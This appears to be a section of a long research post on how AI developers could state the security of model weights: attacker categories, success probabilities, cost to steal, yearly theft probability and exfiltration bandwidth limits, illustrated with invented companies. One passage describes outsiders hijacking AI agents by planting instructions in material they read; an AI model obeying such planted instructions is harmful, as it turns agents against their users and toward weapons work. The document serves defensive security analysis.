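### Can attackers be put in order?

A claim such as "secure up to OC3" assumes that attackers can be ranked from least to most capable. RAND's categories meet this assumption by definition, since each includes all the capacities of those below it. RAND acknowledges that this reduces funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and access to a single scale.

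Ranking attackers by capability works fairly well for outsiders, because a hundred professionals with $10 million can do whatever ten can do with $1 million. Insiders are harder to rank. A senior researcher may have no money or hacking skill, but already has access that an intelligence agency would spend a year trying to get. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. This grouping is sensible for planning a security budget, but it doesn't show that insiders and syndicates are equally likely to steal the weights.

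An estimate for OC4 doesn't necessarily cover insiders, even though a state can recruit one, because recruitment may fail. RAND scores OC4 at 4 for bribes and cooperation, which means that the attempt would fail 20–40% of the time even against an average company. An insider acting alone doesn't need to recruit anybody. At a company with excellent outer defences and lax internal controls, a disgruntled researcher could well have a better chance of stealing the weights than a foreign agency. A safety case should give insiders a separate entry and can keep the other categories as they are.

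A company's own government is also hard to categorize. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state trying to copy the weights in secret. It notes that weights are considerably harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power for operations at home. Staff size doesn't measure the advantage an agency has when it can legally enter the building.

### Does stopping one category stop all the lower ones?

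Thwarting *most* OC4 operations, as RAND's SL4 requires, doesn't guarantee that a system stops every OC3 operation. That guarantee would hold if the system stopped every OC4 operation and OC4 attackers could do everything that OC3 attackers can. Suppose one in ten OC4 operations relies on a bribed employee, and Larkfield stops all the others but none of those. Larkfield could then claim to thwart most OC4 operations while having no defence against insiders, who belong to OC3.

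RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, so a company has to implement everything in SL1 to SL3 before it can meet SL4. A company that follows them will have an insider programme by the time it reaches SL4. But RAND also allows companies to reach the same goals in their own way, and an SL4 claim made on that basis doesn't establish that the company meets the lower levels. More spending on software security doesn't compensate for a gap in physical security, and one forgotten copy of the weights can undo an otherwise thorough defence. A company that claims SL4 by its own route should therefore show separately that it meets the lower levels.

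Even a perfect ladder of attacker categories would apply only to single operations, and weaker attackers may be far more numerous. Suppose an amateur attempt on Larkfield has a 0.1% chance of success and an OC4 operation has a 20% chance. If 1,000 amateurs and one OC4 team each make one independent attempt in a year, the chance that at least one amateur succeeds is about 63%, so Larkfield faces more risk that year from amateurs than from the OC4 team.

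### What counts as protection?

RAND attaches no probability to "likely thwart". A reader might take it to mean that attacks fail more than half the time, or 99 times in 100. Developers' own phrases, such as "highly protected", are no clearer. RAND's experts couldn't agree on what it takes to secure a system at SL4 and SL5, so companies and regulators are unlikely to share an unstated definition of these phrases.

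The lowest score in RAND's vector table is the closest its work comes to a number. RAND describes attacks that score 1 as likely infeasible, and its benchmarks don't require specific measures against them at the matching level. But a score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20%. A hobbyist attempting a military takeover of a data centre and a crime syndicate attempting a side-channel attack both score 1, though the hobbyist's chance is presumably nil and the syndicate's might be 15%.

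Suppose an OC3 operation has a 1% chance of stealing one developer's weights and a 20% chance of stealing another's. Both developers could truthfully write that their systems can likely thwart OC3, since each would stop most such operations. But a syndicate that could keep trying, with the same chance each time, would need an average of 100 attempts to succeed against the first developer and five against the second. A safety case that treats theft by a syndicate as a route to catastrophe needs to distinguish between these two levels of risk.

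Common Criteria evaluators avoid the ambiguity by determining whether a vulnerability is exploitable at all. This works better for a smartcard than for a company, because an evaluator can test whether a given attack breaks the card. Whether somebody can bribe a member of Larkfield's staff depends on whom they approach and when, so the answer should be given as a probability.

### A success probability for each category

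The most informative version of the claim keeps RAND's categories and replaces "protected against" with a probability for each. Larkfield might publish the following table, shown here with invented figures. Each figure is the chance that one operation begun in 2027 will obtain a working copy of Model A's weights, given all of Larkfield's defences.

| Category | Success probability |
| --- | --- |
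| OC1 | 0.01% |
| OC2 | 0.1% |
| OC3, outside group | 2% |
| OC3, insider | 8% |
| OC4 | 25% |
| OC5 | 70% |

These figures describe complete thefts from Larkfield, so nobody can derive them from RAND's scores. Like RAND's scores, they should describe the most capable operation in each category. OC4 ranges from operations slightly more capable than a crime syndicate to those with 100 people and $10 million, and an average over that range would understate the danger from the most capable attackers. The 70% for OC5 would be embarrassing to publish, but it is compatible with Anthropic's admission about nation-state attackers.

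Critics can dispute each estimate in a table like this separately. Someone who knows how Larkfield vets its staff may think 8% is too low for insiders but accept the other estimates. The table also shows that the same security can pass or fail depending on the threshold the company chooses. If "protected" means a success probability below 5%, Larkfield is protected against outside syndicates but not against insiders, and can't claim SL3. If it means below 10%, Larkfield is protected against both.

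## Security stated as the cost of stealing the weights

Larkfield's cost claim was that an attacker should expect to spend $40 million to obtain its weights, including failed attempts. A price is easy to understand, and a reader can compare it with what the weights are worth to a thief. But "it costs $X to steal the weights" can refer to at least three quantities, which may differ by a factor of several hundred.

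### Three prices for one theft

Imagine a developer whose attackers can choose from three routes. The figures are illustrations.

| Route | Cost of one attempt (c) | Success probability (q) | Expected cost of a success (c/q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $50,000 | 0.1% | $50 million |
| B | $2 million | 10% | $20 million |
| C | $15 million | 50% | $30 million |

Route A is the cheapest known route to try. It costs $50,000, the least anyone could spend and still get the weights, but it has the highest expected cost per success. One attempt on route B costs $2 million and succeeds one time in ten, so the expected cost of a success is $20 million. A journalist could honestly report the $50,000, and the developer could honestly report the $20 million. In a safety case, the cost to steal should mean the lowest expected cost of a success, which here is $20 million.

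The formula c/q can be derived from the attacker's expected cost, C. The attacker pays c for the first attempt, which fails with probability 1 − q. If attempts are independent, an attacker who fails still expects to pay C. So C = c + (1 − q)C, which gives C = c/q.

An attacker can steal these weights with much less than $20 million, though. One attacker in ten succeeds on the first attempt, for $2 million. An attacker with $10 million can afford five attempts and has a 41% chance of success, while one with $20 million fails 35% of the time. The ratio also doesn't show how much money an attacker needs for each attempt. Larkfield's $40 million could come from $2 million attempts that work 5% of the time or from $20 million attempts that work half the time. A gang with $3 million could afford only the first kind. A developer should therefore publish the cost per attempt, c, and the chance of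 success, q, as well as the ratio.

Attempts on one developer are rarely independent, since they all meet the same defences and nobody knows exactly how good those are. Suppose a developer thinks q on route B is equally likely to be 19% (poor defences) or 1% (excellent defences). The average is still 10%, but the expected cost of a success is $10.5 million in the first case and $200 million in the second, which averages about $105 million. Uncertainty has raised the expected cost to about five times the original $20 million, even though there is now an even chance that stealing the weights costs only about half the original figure. A developer who is unsure of q should report the low figure next to the average.

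### Catching a failed attempt

The formula also requires that the attacker can keep trying on the same terms. Suppose instead that the developer notices some of the failed attempts on route B and, whenever it does, closes the route and locks the attacker out. The attacker then has to begin a new campaign, which costs $5 million for fresh tools and access before the first attempt. If the developer notices a share d of failed attempts, a campaign ends in theft with probability q / (q + (1 − q)d). Again with invented figures:

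| Failed attempts noticed | Chance that a campaign ends in theft | Campaigns per theft | Expected cost of a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1 | $25 million |
| Half | 18% | 5.5 | $47.5 million |
| All | 10% | 10 | $70 million |

Each total is $20 million for ten attempts plus $5 million for each campaign. Lockout doesn't change the cost of the attempts, but it makes the attacker pay the starting cost repeatedly. Lockout matters even more to an attacker who gets only one campaign. If the developer notices half of the failures, that attacker's chance of success stays at 18% however much money is available.

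This may be optimistic against a state. RAND notes that most "advanced persistent threats" (well-resourced intruders such as state hackers) go undiscovered for years. To claim credit for lockout, a developer needs evidence that it would notice failed attempts by these attackers as well as by amateurs.

### Cost to break, and what bounties reveal

The idea of measuring security in money comes from economics. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) tried to explain why software companies sold insecure products. Schechter argued that customers would pay for security but had no way to compare it, so vendors competed on lists of security features. Schechter proposed measuring security by its cost to break, "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". Cryptographers already did something similar, pricing an attack on a cipher using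 the cheapest equipment and best known techniques. If breaking a system costs at least $1,000, the system is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

Cost to break is narrower than cost to steal. It is the price of a flaw in one product, while stealing weights may take several flaws, or none if an employee helps. But unlike most measures of security, cost to break has market prices as evidence.

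If a company buys a working exploit (a way to use a flaw to break in) for $100,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the product cost at most $100,000 to break. For a lower limit, Schechter proposed that the vendor offer a fixed reward for every flaw, fix each one reported, and continue until the reports stop. The vendor can then claim that breaking the product costs at least the reward. To avoid overpaying, it can start with a small reward and raise it gradually. The security company RSA had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke the keys used in its cipher, which Schechter considered a reassuring lower limit.

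Suppose Larkfield offers $1 million to any outside tester who can copy a harmless marker file from the server that holds its weights. If a tester collects the reward, Larkfield learns that a competent outsider could get that far at a cost low enough to make the $1 million worthwhile.

If nobody collects, Larkfield learns less. A tester will take part only if the chance of winning times the reward exceeds the cost of trying, so c/q might be above $1 million. But it might also be that few capable people tried, so Larkfield would need to know how many did and for how long. Its rules would surely forbid bribery and break-ins, so the bounty provides no evidence about those routes. An intelligence agency with a way in would hardly reveal it for $1 million. Schechter's reasoning also depends on criminals offering less than the vendor. That may be true for a flaw in an office program, but it is doubtful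 for a leading model's weights. The results of RSA's challenge were easier to interpret because anyone could attack the keys at home and there was only one kind of attack to price.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic uses an uncollected reward as evidence about a related risk, which is that outsiders could hijack its AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents read, then use them for weapons work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues that anyone who could do this reliably would already be doing it to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and that no significant operation of this kind has succeeded as far as it knows. This is some evidence that the hijacking is hard. But unlike someone claiming a bounty, a successful hijacker has reason to stay hidden, so the strength of the argument depends on how well Anthropic can detect hijackings.

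### When does theft pay?

A thief who wants money will attack when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

q × V > c + expected penalties

Here V is what the weights are worth to that thief. If route B carries a 5% chance of a punishment that the thief would pay $20 million to avoid, the expected penalty is $1 million, and the attack is profitable if the weights are worth more than $30 million. If a buyer is offering $100 million, the developer has to push q below 3% or c above $9 million to make theft unprofitable.

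Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, extend this calculation to a thief who uses one flaw in widely used software to rob one victim after another. The expected profit from each theft is the loot times the chance of success, minus the fine times the chance of conviction. The thief can continue until somebody discovers the flaw and the vendor repairs it, so the flaw's total value is the expected profit from one theft divided by the chance that each use exposes it. For illustration, with a 50% chance of success, $1 million in loot, a 5% chance of a $2 million fine and a 25% chance of exposure, the flaw is worth $1.6 million to the thief. Doubling the chance of exposure halves that to $800,000, even if the chance of conviction stays the same.

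AI developers use much of the same software as everyone else, so a thief may have already recovered the cost of finding a flaw by using it on other victims. A developer therefore can't assume its weights are safe just because finding a new flaw would cost more than they're worth. Schechter and Smith conclude that organisations should share what they learn about attacks, since a victim that exposes a flaw makes it less valuable against every other target.

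They consider insiders simpler to analyse because an insider usually commits one crime against one employer, so the value of what is stolen can be compared directly with the cost of stealing it. An employee's out-of-pocket costs may be close to zero. In that case the expected penalty is nearly the only deterrent, and a cost claim that omits it would make the weights look almost free to steal.

The deterrence condition is least useful for the attackers of greatest concern in a safety case. Schechter and Smith assume thieves who avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money. They contrast these thieves with terrorists, who benefit from damage even when they can't keep any loot and may feel they have little to lose if caught. An activist who wants to publish the weights on principle doesn't need a buyer either. A developer can use the condition to argue that few profit-seeking thieves will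 try, but needs a separate argument about everyone else.

### What the weights are worth, and to whom

Stealing the weights would save a rival company the cost of developing an equivalent model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A rival shouldn't spend much more on theft than on developing its own model, unless it lacks the chips or is in a great hurry. It would also struggle to use the weights openly. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a developer could identify a stolen copy by training a secret passphrase into its model and trying the phrase on the suspected copy. Banerjee also expects the weights to reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer built it, which limits their value for designing the next model.

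A criminal who steals the weights would have trouble selling them. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia couldn't profit by selling public access to a stolen model, because established companies can run models more cheaply at scale. A gang would presumably do worse. It might instead sell the weights to a government, and Banerjee mentions a possible price of $100 million or more but doubts they would fetch that much. The price is a guess from a post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, and no public record of sales exists to check it against.

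The value of stolen weights is hardest to estimate for states, which may want the model for intelligence work, weapons or research, none of which has a market value. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be worth stealing if it greatly sped up AI research, for example by making the thief's own research five times as fast. A $40 million cost would not deter a government that believed this, since attackers in RAND's top category can spend up to $1 billion on one operation.

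The weights shouldn't be worth much more to any thief than the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same abilities. One alternative is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported a warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that China-based AI companies were distilling leading American models. In February, Anthropic had described campaigns by three Chinese developers, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These companies are plausible customers for stolen weights, but they already had another source of the models' abilities.

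Distillation may be getting harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Suppose a rival could once distil a satisfactory copy for $10 million. After a 90% cut, it would need ten times as many exchanges to get the same data, which might cost $100 million. At $10 million, distillation is cheaper than theft by route B, which pays only if the weights are worth more than $30 million. At $100 million, theft is cheaper, even though the security of the weights hasn't changed.

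Anthropic argued in August that closing other routes makes theft more attractive, which fits this calculation. According to ai.rud.is, the measures that Anthropic expects to have this effect include distillation defences and limits on customers' right to have no data retained. A developer that introduces such measures should recalculate V as well as c and q. Developers should still defend against distillation, because distilled models can also spread dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

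Openly available models limit the value of theft too. The ai.rud.is blogger considers GLM 5.3, which anyone can obtain, as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. If so, a stolen copy of Mythos 5 would be worth little to most thieves. Neither limit applies well to Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, and no open model is known to match it. thezvi therefore has good reason to single out Model 2 as a model whose theft would be "extremely bad".

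### States have already paid for their tools

RAND objects to using an attack's cost to judge whether a state could carry it out. An analyst might estimate that buying or developing a way to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000, but a state agency may already have one. Because the agency routinely develops such capabilities and reuses them many times, one more operation costs it far less than building everything from scratch.

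The figures that RAND cites make this plausible. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion to training. North Korea allegedly spends around $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations. The $500,000 flaw is a small purchase for an organisation with a budget of that size, which may already have bought it to use against another target.

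Schechter had already raised this problem in his caveat about spreading costs over ten thefts, but RAND's version is more serious because a state can spread them over hundreds of operations. Any claim that gives a single price for all attackers therefore fails. The best response is to report marginal and full costs separately for each attacker category. Larkfield's table might look like this, with invented costs and the success probabilities from its earlier table.

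| Category | Success probability | Cost of one more attempt | Marginal cost to steal | Tools and access | Full cost to steal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC3, outside group | 2% | $400,000 | $20 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| OC3, insider | 8% | $4,000 | $50,000 | None | $50,000 |
| OC4 | 25% | $1 million | $4 million | $36 million | $40 million |
| OC5 | 70% | $70 million | $100 million | $500 million | $600 million |

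Larkfield's original $40 million is the full cost for an OC4 attacker, which would need to spend only $4 million on top of what it has already spent. That is a fifth of the marginal cost for a crime syndicate, so the better-equipped attacker can steal the weights for less. The insider's $50,000 correctly shows that Larkfield can't rely on expense to stop its own staff, though it would look absurd as the headline figure.

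A reader who wants to know whether an existing agency would bother to attack Larkfield needs the marginal cost. The full cost matters for a group that can't yet carry out such an attack and is deciding whether to develop the capability. A developer that publishes only the full cost is describing an attacker who starts from nothing, which may not be true of any state.

An attempt has a marginal cost even for an agency that already owns everything it needs, because using a tool may expose it. Schechter and Smith's model treats exposure as a loss to the thief, who can no longer use the flaw elsewhere, and the same logic applies to a state that never fears a fine. The $1 million cost of an OC4 attempt in Larkfield's table consists of $600,000 in wages and other spending, plus $400,000 for a 20% chance of exposing a tool that the agency values at $2 million. Better detection therefore raises the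 cost for states too, by an amount that depends on how much they value the tool.

An outsider can't easily observe any of this. RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, so the figures for states are the least certain in the table, though they may matter most. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from December in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. That level is meant to stop criminals but not states. If the report is accurate, a full-cost figure would make these companies look safest from states, the attackers they are least able to stop.

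### How AI makes a price expire

*Economics of Information Security*, an overview of research in the field, describes many of the variables in an attacker's budget as hard to measure and quick to change. This was already true before anyone had AI to help, and AI systems that can hack now make these variables change faster.

Pre-release evaluations of Mythos 5 found a meaningful leap in its hacking ability, according to ai.rud.is. A cost estimate made before such a leap could be far too high after it. AI may reduce the cost of some steps of an attack more than others, so a developer should estimate the costs of discovering and exploiting flaws separately. If only exploitation becomes cheaper, attackers who use flaws that others have already found save the most, and slow repairs become more dangerous.

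Finding and exploiting flaws is only part of an attack. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic considers AI's effect more pronounced across the whole attack, where it lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Suppose a $2 million attempt on route B consists of $1.5 million for skilled labour and $500,000 for bribes. If AI cuts the labour cost by 90%, the attempt costs $650,000. With q still at 10%, the expected cost of a success falls from $20 million to $6.5 million. It can't fall below $5 million unless the bribes get cheaper or the attempts succeed more often.

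Cheaper attacks also make more targets profitable. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a simple model by Carlini and colleagues, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. If that cost is $500,000 and each victim yields $5,000, the attacker needs 100 victims to break even. If the cost falls to $50,000, the attacker needs only 10. An AI developer may run specialised software that only a few organisations use. Having so few users once gave such software some protection, because hardly anyone would pay to search it for flaws, but that protection weakens as searching gets cheaper.

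Defenders have the same tools. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. When such projects fix a flaw before an attacker finds it, the cost of stealing the weights goes back up. Anthropic still expects attackers to gain faster than defenders, according to ai.rud.is. Nobody has measured the net effect on the cost of theft, and it probably differs between attacks that depend on software and those that depend on a dishonest employee.

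A cost claim should therefore include an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner. Larkfield could write, still with invented figures, that on 1 January 2027 an OC4 attacker who already has the tools and access should expect to spend $4 million to obtain a working copy of Model A's weights, and that an attacker who starts from nothing should expect to spend $40 million. Both figures would expire on 30 June 2027, or sooner if any new AI model could complete Larkfield's own set of practice attacks at less than half the present cost.

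## Security stated as a probability of theft

A cost claim doesn't show how many attackers are willing to pay that cost. A theft probability is the chance that at least one attempt by anyone obtains the weights within a stated period, so it has to account for that number. Larkfield put its theft probability at 3% for 2027. A developer can calculate such a figure from simpler estimates, and readers can see from the calculation what they have to believe to accept the result.

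### From attempts to a yearly figure

The calculation needs two numbers for each attacker category: λ (lambda), the number of attempts to expect in a year, and q, the success probability. Their product, λq, is the number of thefts to expect from that category in a year. Adding up the products for all categories gives Σλq, and the theft probability for the year is

P = 1 − exp(−Σλq)

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponential turns an expected number of thefts into the chance of at least one. To derive it, divide the year into n intervals, each so short that two thefts in the same interval are practically impossible. The chance of a theft in any one interval is Σλq/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without a theft is (1 − Σλq/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−Σλq), and P is whatever remains. For a period of T years, multiply Σλq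 by T first.

Take a second imaginary developer, Ashby, with better defences than Larkfield. All its figures are illustrations.

| Category | Attempts a year (λ) | Success probability (q) | Expected thefts a year (λq) | Chance of at least one theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC3 | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 2% |
| OC4 | 2 | 3% | 0.06 | 6% |
| OC5 | 0.3 | 40% | 0.12 | 11% |
| All | | | 0.20 | 18% |

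Ashby's theft probability is about 18%, slightly less than the 0.20 expected thefts because more than one theft could occur in a year. OC4 and OC5 make only about a tenth of the attempts but account for nine tenths of the expected thefts. If Ashby became completely immune to crime syndicates, the probability would fall only to 16.5%. A truthful claim that Ashby is highly protected against crime syndicates would therefore cover only a tenth of its risk.

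P depends most on the inputs that are hardest to check. An OC5 rate of 0.3 means roughly one operation every three years. Hardly anyone outside the agencies involved could count these operations, so the rate has to come largely from specialists' judgement. If the true rate is 0.6, P rises to 27%. By contrast, doubling the OC3 attempts, which Ashby has a better chance of counting, raises P by less than two percentage points.

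Leaving out a category has the same effect as assuming it never succeeds. Ashby's table has no row for insiders. If one insider attempt every two years is realistic, with an 8% chance of success, including it raises the total to 0.24 and P to 21%.

An "attempt" can be a single intrusion or a year-long campaign, as long as λ and q use the same unit. If each of Ashby's 20 OC3 attempts consists of 20 intrusions, Ashby could also count 400 attempts with a 0.005% chance each, and the product would still be 0.02. But pairing 400 attempts with the original 0.1% would raise P to 44%. This mistake is easy to make when λ comes from a log of blocked intrusions and q comes from specialists who were thinking of whole campaigns.

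Like Larkfield's 3%, the figure also depends on the period it covers. If Ashby reported every three to six months, as Anthropic expects to, and each report covered only the time until the next, the figure would be between 5% and 10%. Over five years it would be 63%.

### What has to be independent

The formula is exact only under four assumptions:

- Attempts arrive at a steady average rate, and one attempt doesn't make another more likely.
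- Each attempt in a category has the same chance of success, whatever happened to earlier ones.
- The categories don't affect one another.
- The strength of the defences doesn't affect how many people attack.

None of these is quite true. News of a serious software flaw can lead several groups to attack the same target in the same week. A developer that catches one intruder will usually fix the weakness before the next arrives, and a state may buy access from a criminal gang that already has it. Touzet and colleagues criticise public attempts to quantify AI risk for often overlooking dependencies between events. Overlooking them can make an estimate too high or too low.

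If the expected number of thefts is right, dependence between attempts makes the formula overstate the probability of theft. Suppose nine in ten of Ashby's years are quiet, with 0.1 expected thefts each, and in the tenth a flaw in widely used software raises the expected number to 1.1. The average is still 0.20, but the chance of at least one theft in a random year is 15% rather than the 18% the formula gives, because more of the thefts fall in the same year. The chance of theft in the bad year is 67%, which the average doesn't show.

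Dependence within a single attempt is more dangerous because ignoring it makes the estimate of q too low. If two layers of defence each stop 90% of intruders and fail independently, 1% of intruders get past both. But if one careless administrator is responsible for both layers, an intruder who gets past the first might get past the second half the time, and 5% would get past both. An analyst who multiplies the failure rates of defences without checking what they have in common can easily get a success probability several times too small.

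### Assuming that the attack happens

Security analysts at nuclear sites have the same trouble with λ. Armed raids on plutonium stores are too rare to yield a meaningful frequency, and past raids wouldn't reveal what a terrorist group is planning now. Their usual formula, which comes from work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, is

R = P_A × (1 − P_I × P_N) × C

The risk is R = P_A × (1 − P_I × P_N) × C, where P_A is the probability of an attack during the period and C is the severity of the consequences. P_I is the probability of interruption, meaning that the guards detect the intruders and reach them before they finish. P_N is the probability of neutralisation, meaning that the guards then defeat them. Analysts often assume that the attack happens, setting P_A to 1, and call the result conditional risk. Without C, this is 1 − P_I × P_N, the probability that the defence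 fails. If guards interrupt 80% of attacks and win 90% of the resulting confrontations, the defence fails against 28% of attacks.

Interruption depends on when the alarm sounds as well as whether it does. If the guards need six minutes to arrive, the alarm must sound while the intruders still have more than six minutes of work left. Even a perfect sensor on the last door may therefore add nothing to the probability of interruption, P_I.

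For model weights, interruption would mean that security staff notice the intrusion and respond before a usable copy leaves. Neutralisation would mean that their response stops the theft because they cut the right connection and the intruder has no other way in. The comparison with nuclear material understates the difficulty for AI developers in one respect. An inventory will show that plutonium is missing, and police can pursue it and bring it back. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not discover the theft, and couldn't retrieve the copy if it did.

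An analyst can estimate conditional risk without guessing what foreign governments intend. In the nuclear industry, the authorities describe an attacker that a site must be able to withstand, known as the design basis threat, and the operator works out how well the site would hold up against it. RAND's attacker categories could serve the same purpose for AI developers. A developer can also test much of the estimate by staging an intrusion and timing its staff's response, whereas no exercise can test whether a foreign government will decide to attack.

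Nobody can tell how much risk there is in a year from a probability of theft that is conditional on an attempt. An OC5 operation against Ashby is 400 times as likely to succeed as an OC3 operation by a crime syndicate, but OC5 contributes only six times as many expected thefts because syndicates try much more often. A regulator also couldn't compare a conditional probability with the risk from jailbreaks, for which Anthropic has given a frequency.

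Assuming an attack can overstate or understate the yearly risk. For OC5, the conditional figure is 40%, well above the 11% chance of a theft in a year. For OC3, the conditional figure is 0.1% but the yearly chance is 2%, because P_A = 1 stands for one attack and Ashby expects twenty in the year. A conditional figure is a safe upper limit for the year only if no more than one attack of that kind will occur.

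A safety case can combine the two approaches. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of the wider risk. An AI developer could likewise commit to specific defences against the worst thefts, state how likely its defences are to fail if attacked by each category of attacker, and give P, the probability of theft, as a separate and less certain estimate.

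### What the record of thefts can support

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they noted reports of other breaches at AI companies. Weights had already leaked, however, from outsiders who had received them from the developer. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later somebody posted the file on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Larkfield's definition covers copies taken "from any place where the company keeps them", so it would probably exclude both leaks, even though they made the weights public.

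Two break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American start-up that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, are harder to classify. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the first affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) instead linked the exposure of datasets and other AI-related data to the second, in which the attackers came through an outside cloud provider. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, specifically mentioned unfinished model weights. None of these reports shows that the attackers took a working copy of a finished model, and the models were not those of a leading developer.

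The case still bears on how to count thefts. 杨, citing the company's updated notice, reports that Fireworks had found no sign of leaked model data when it published its first notice on 9 October. Anyone who recorded "no theft" that week would have had to reconsider a month later. The attackers also seem to have been after something other than the weights, since 杨 describes their aim as stealing access credentials to resell. Greig reports that this business can run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges to a victim in a day. A developer that counts only attacks aimed at its weights will therefore set λ too low, because intruders who came for something else may take the weights if they find them.

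Even a record with no thefts supports only a weak claim about risk. Suppose five comparable developers have each operated for three years without a theft, for a total of 15 company-years. If the expected number of thefts per company-year is r, the chance of such a record is exp(−15r). By convention, statisticians reject values of r that would make this record less than 5% likely. Since exp(−3) is about 5%, the upper limit on r is about 3/15, or 0.20. This is the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

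The 15 clean years are therefore consistent with a risk of up to about 20% a year. This is also Ashby's total, so the record couldn't show that Ashby's estimate was too pessimistic. The industry would need about 100 company-years without a theft to support Larkfield's 3% from the record alone. The 15 clean years also do little to distinguish 3% from 0.3%, since such a record is 63% likely at the higher risk and 96% likely at the lower.

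The rule also assumes that every theft becomes publicly known. If only half do, the record limits the rate of known thefts to 0.20 a year, so the true rate could be as high as 0.40 and the yearly probability of theft as high as 33%. If only a quarter do, that probability could be as high as 55%. This is a serious weakness because well-resourced intruders often go undiscovered for years, and a company may have reasons not to announce a theft it discovers.

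A single disputed case can also change the upper limit substantially. If one of the five developers had suffered a leak like Meta's and the definition of theft covered it, the limit would rise from 0.20 thefts a year to about 0.32. The rule also treats all 15 company-years as alike, but a company's experience in 2023, when models were less valuable and attackers less capable, may be a poor guide to 2027. If only the latest five company-years are comparable, the upper limit is 0.60.

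The record is stronger evidence against very high estimates. If each developer had a 50% chance of losing its weights every year, the chance of 15 years without a theft would be about 1 in 33,000. But this also assumes that thefts become public. If only one in ten did, there would still be a 35% chance of no publicly known thefts over that period.

### How long does the copying take?

Some parts of q depend less on judgement. A developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights, and the cap sets a minimum time for copying a file of known size. Suppose Ashby's cap is 1 megabyte per second and its weights occupy 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. Copying them would take at least 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

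If Ashby's staff have a 10% chance each day of noticing the copying and stopping it, the chance that they miss it for all 23 days is 0.9²³, or about 9%. The next table shows the share of attempts that finish copying for different daily chances of detection and different limits, under the same illustrative assumptions.

| Daily chance of detection | 1 megabyte per second (23 days) | 10 megabytes per second (2.3 days) |
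| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 79% | 98% |
| 5% | 31% | 89% |
| 10% | 9% | 78% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 60% |

A slow limit does little to prevent theft when detection is weak, since four in five attempts still finish if the daily chance of detection is 1%. Detection is also much less effective without a slow limit. Ashby can verify the limit far more easily than the daily chance of detection.

The 9% applies only to attackers who have already reached the weights, so it is one factor in q. If a third of OC4 operations get that far and all of them have to copy the file through the limited connection, q is a third of 9%, or 3%, which is the figure in Ashby's table. The result also depends on several other assumptions:

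- The limit covers all the data leaving those machines, and the attacker cannot change it.
- The thief needs the full 2 terabytes. A working copy of half that size would take half as long, and 30% of attempts would finish, so Ashby should use the size of the smallest copy it would count as a theft.
- Detection ends the attempt at once, and what has already left is useless.
- The chance of detection is 10% every day, regardless of what happened on the days before.

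The last assumption is probably the weakest. Staff who overlook the copying on Monday may overlook it on Tuesday for the same reason, perhaps because nobody is reading the relevant log. Suppose Ashby doesn't know how good its monitoring is, and the daily chance of noticing the copying is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is still 10%, but the share of attempts that finish rises to 40%, because about four in five attempts last the full 23 days if the daily chance is 1%. An exercise that tests the monitoring once a year could therefore improve the estimate more than a further cut in the data limit.

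Assuming an instant response is also optimistic. If the staff need three days to trace the copying and cut it off, they have to notice it within the first 20 days, and the share of thefts that finish rises to 12%. At 10 megabytes per second, the copying takes only 2.3 days, so the staff would always be too late, as nuclear guards are when they detect a thief only at the last door.

Work on checking model outputs, such as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025), aims to tighten this kind of bound by limiting how much other information could leave with a model's ordinary answers.

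### Attackers who choose after they have looked

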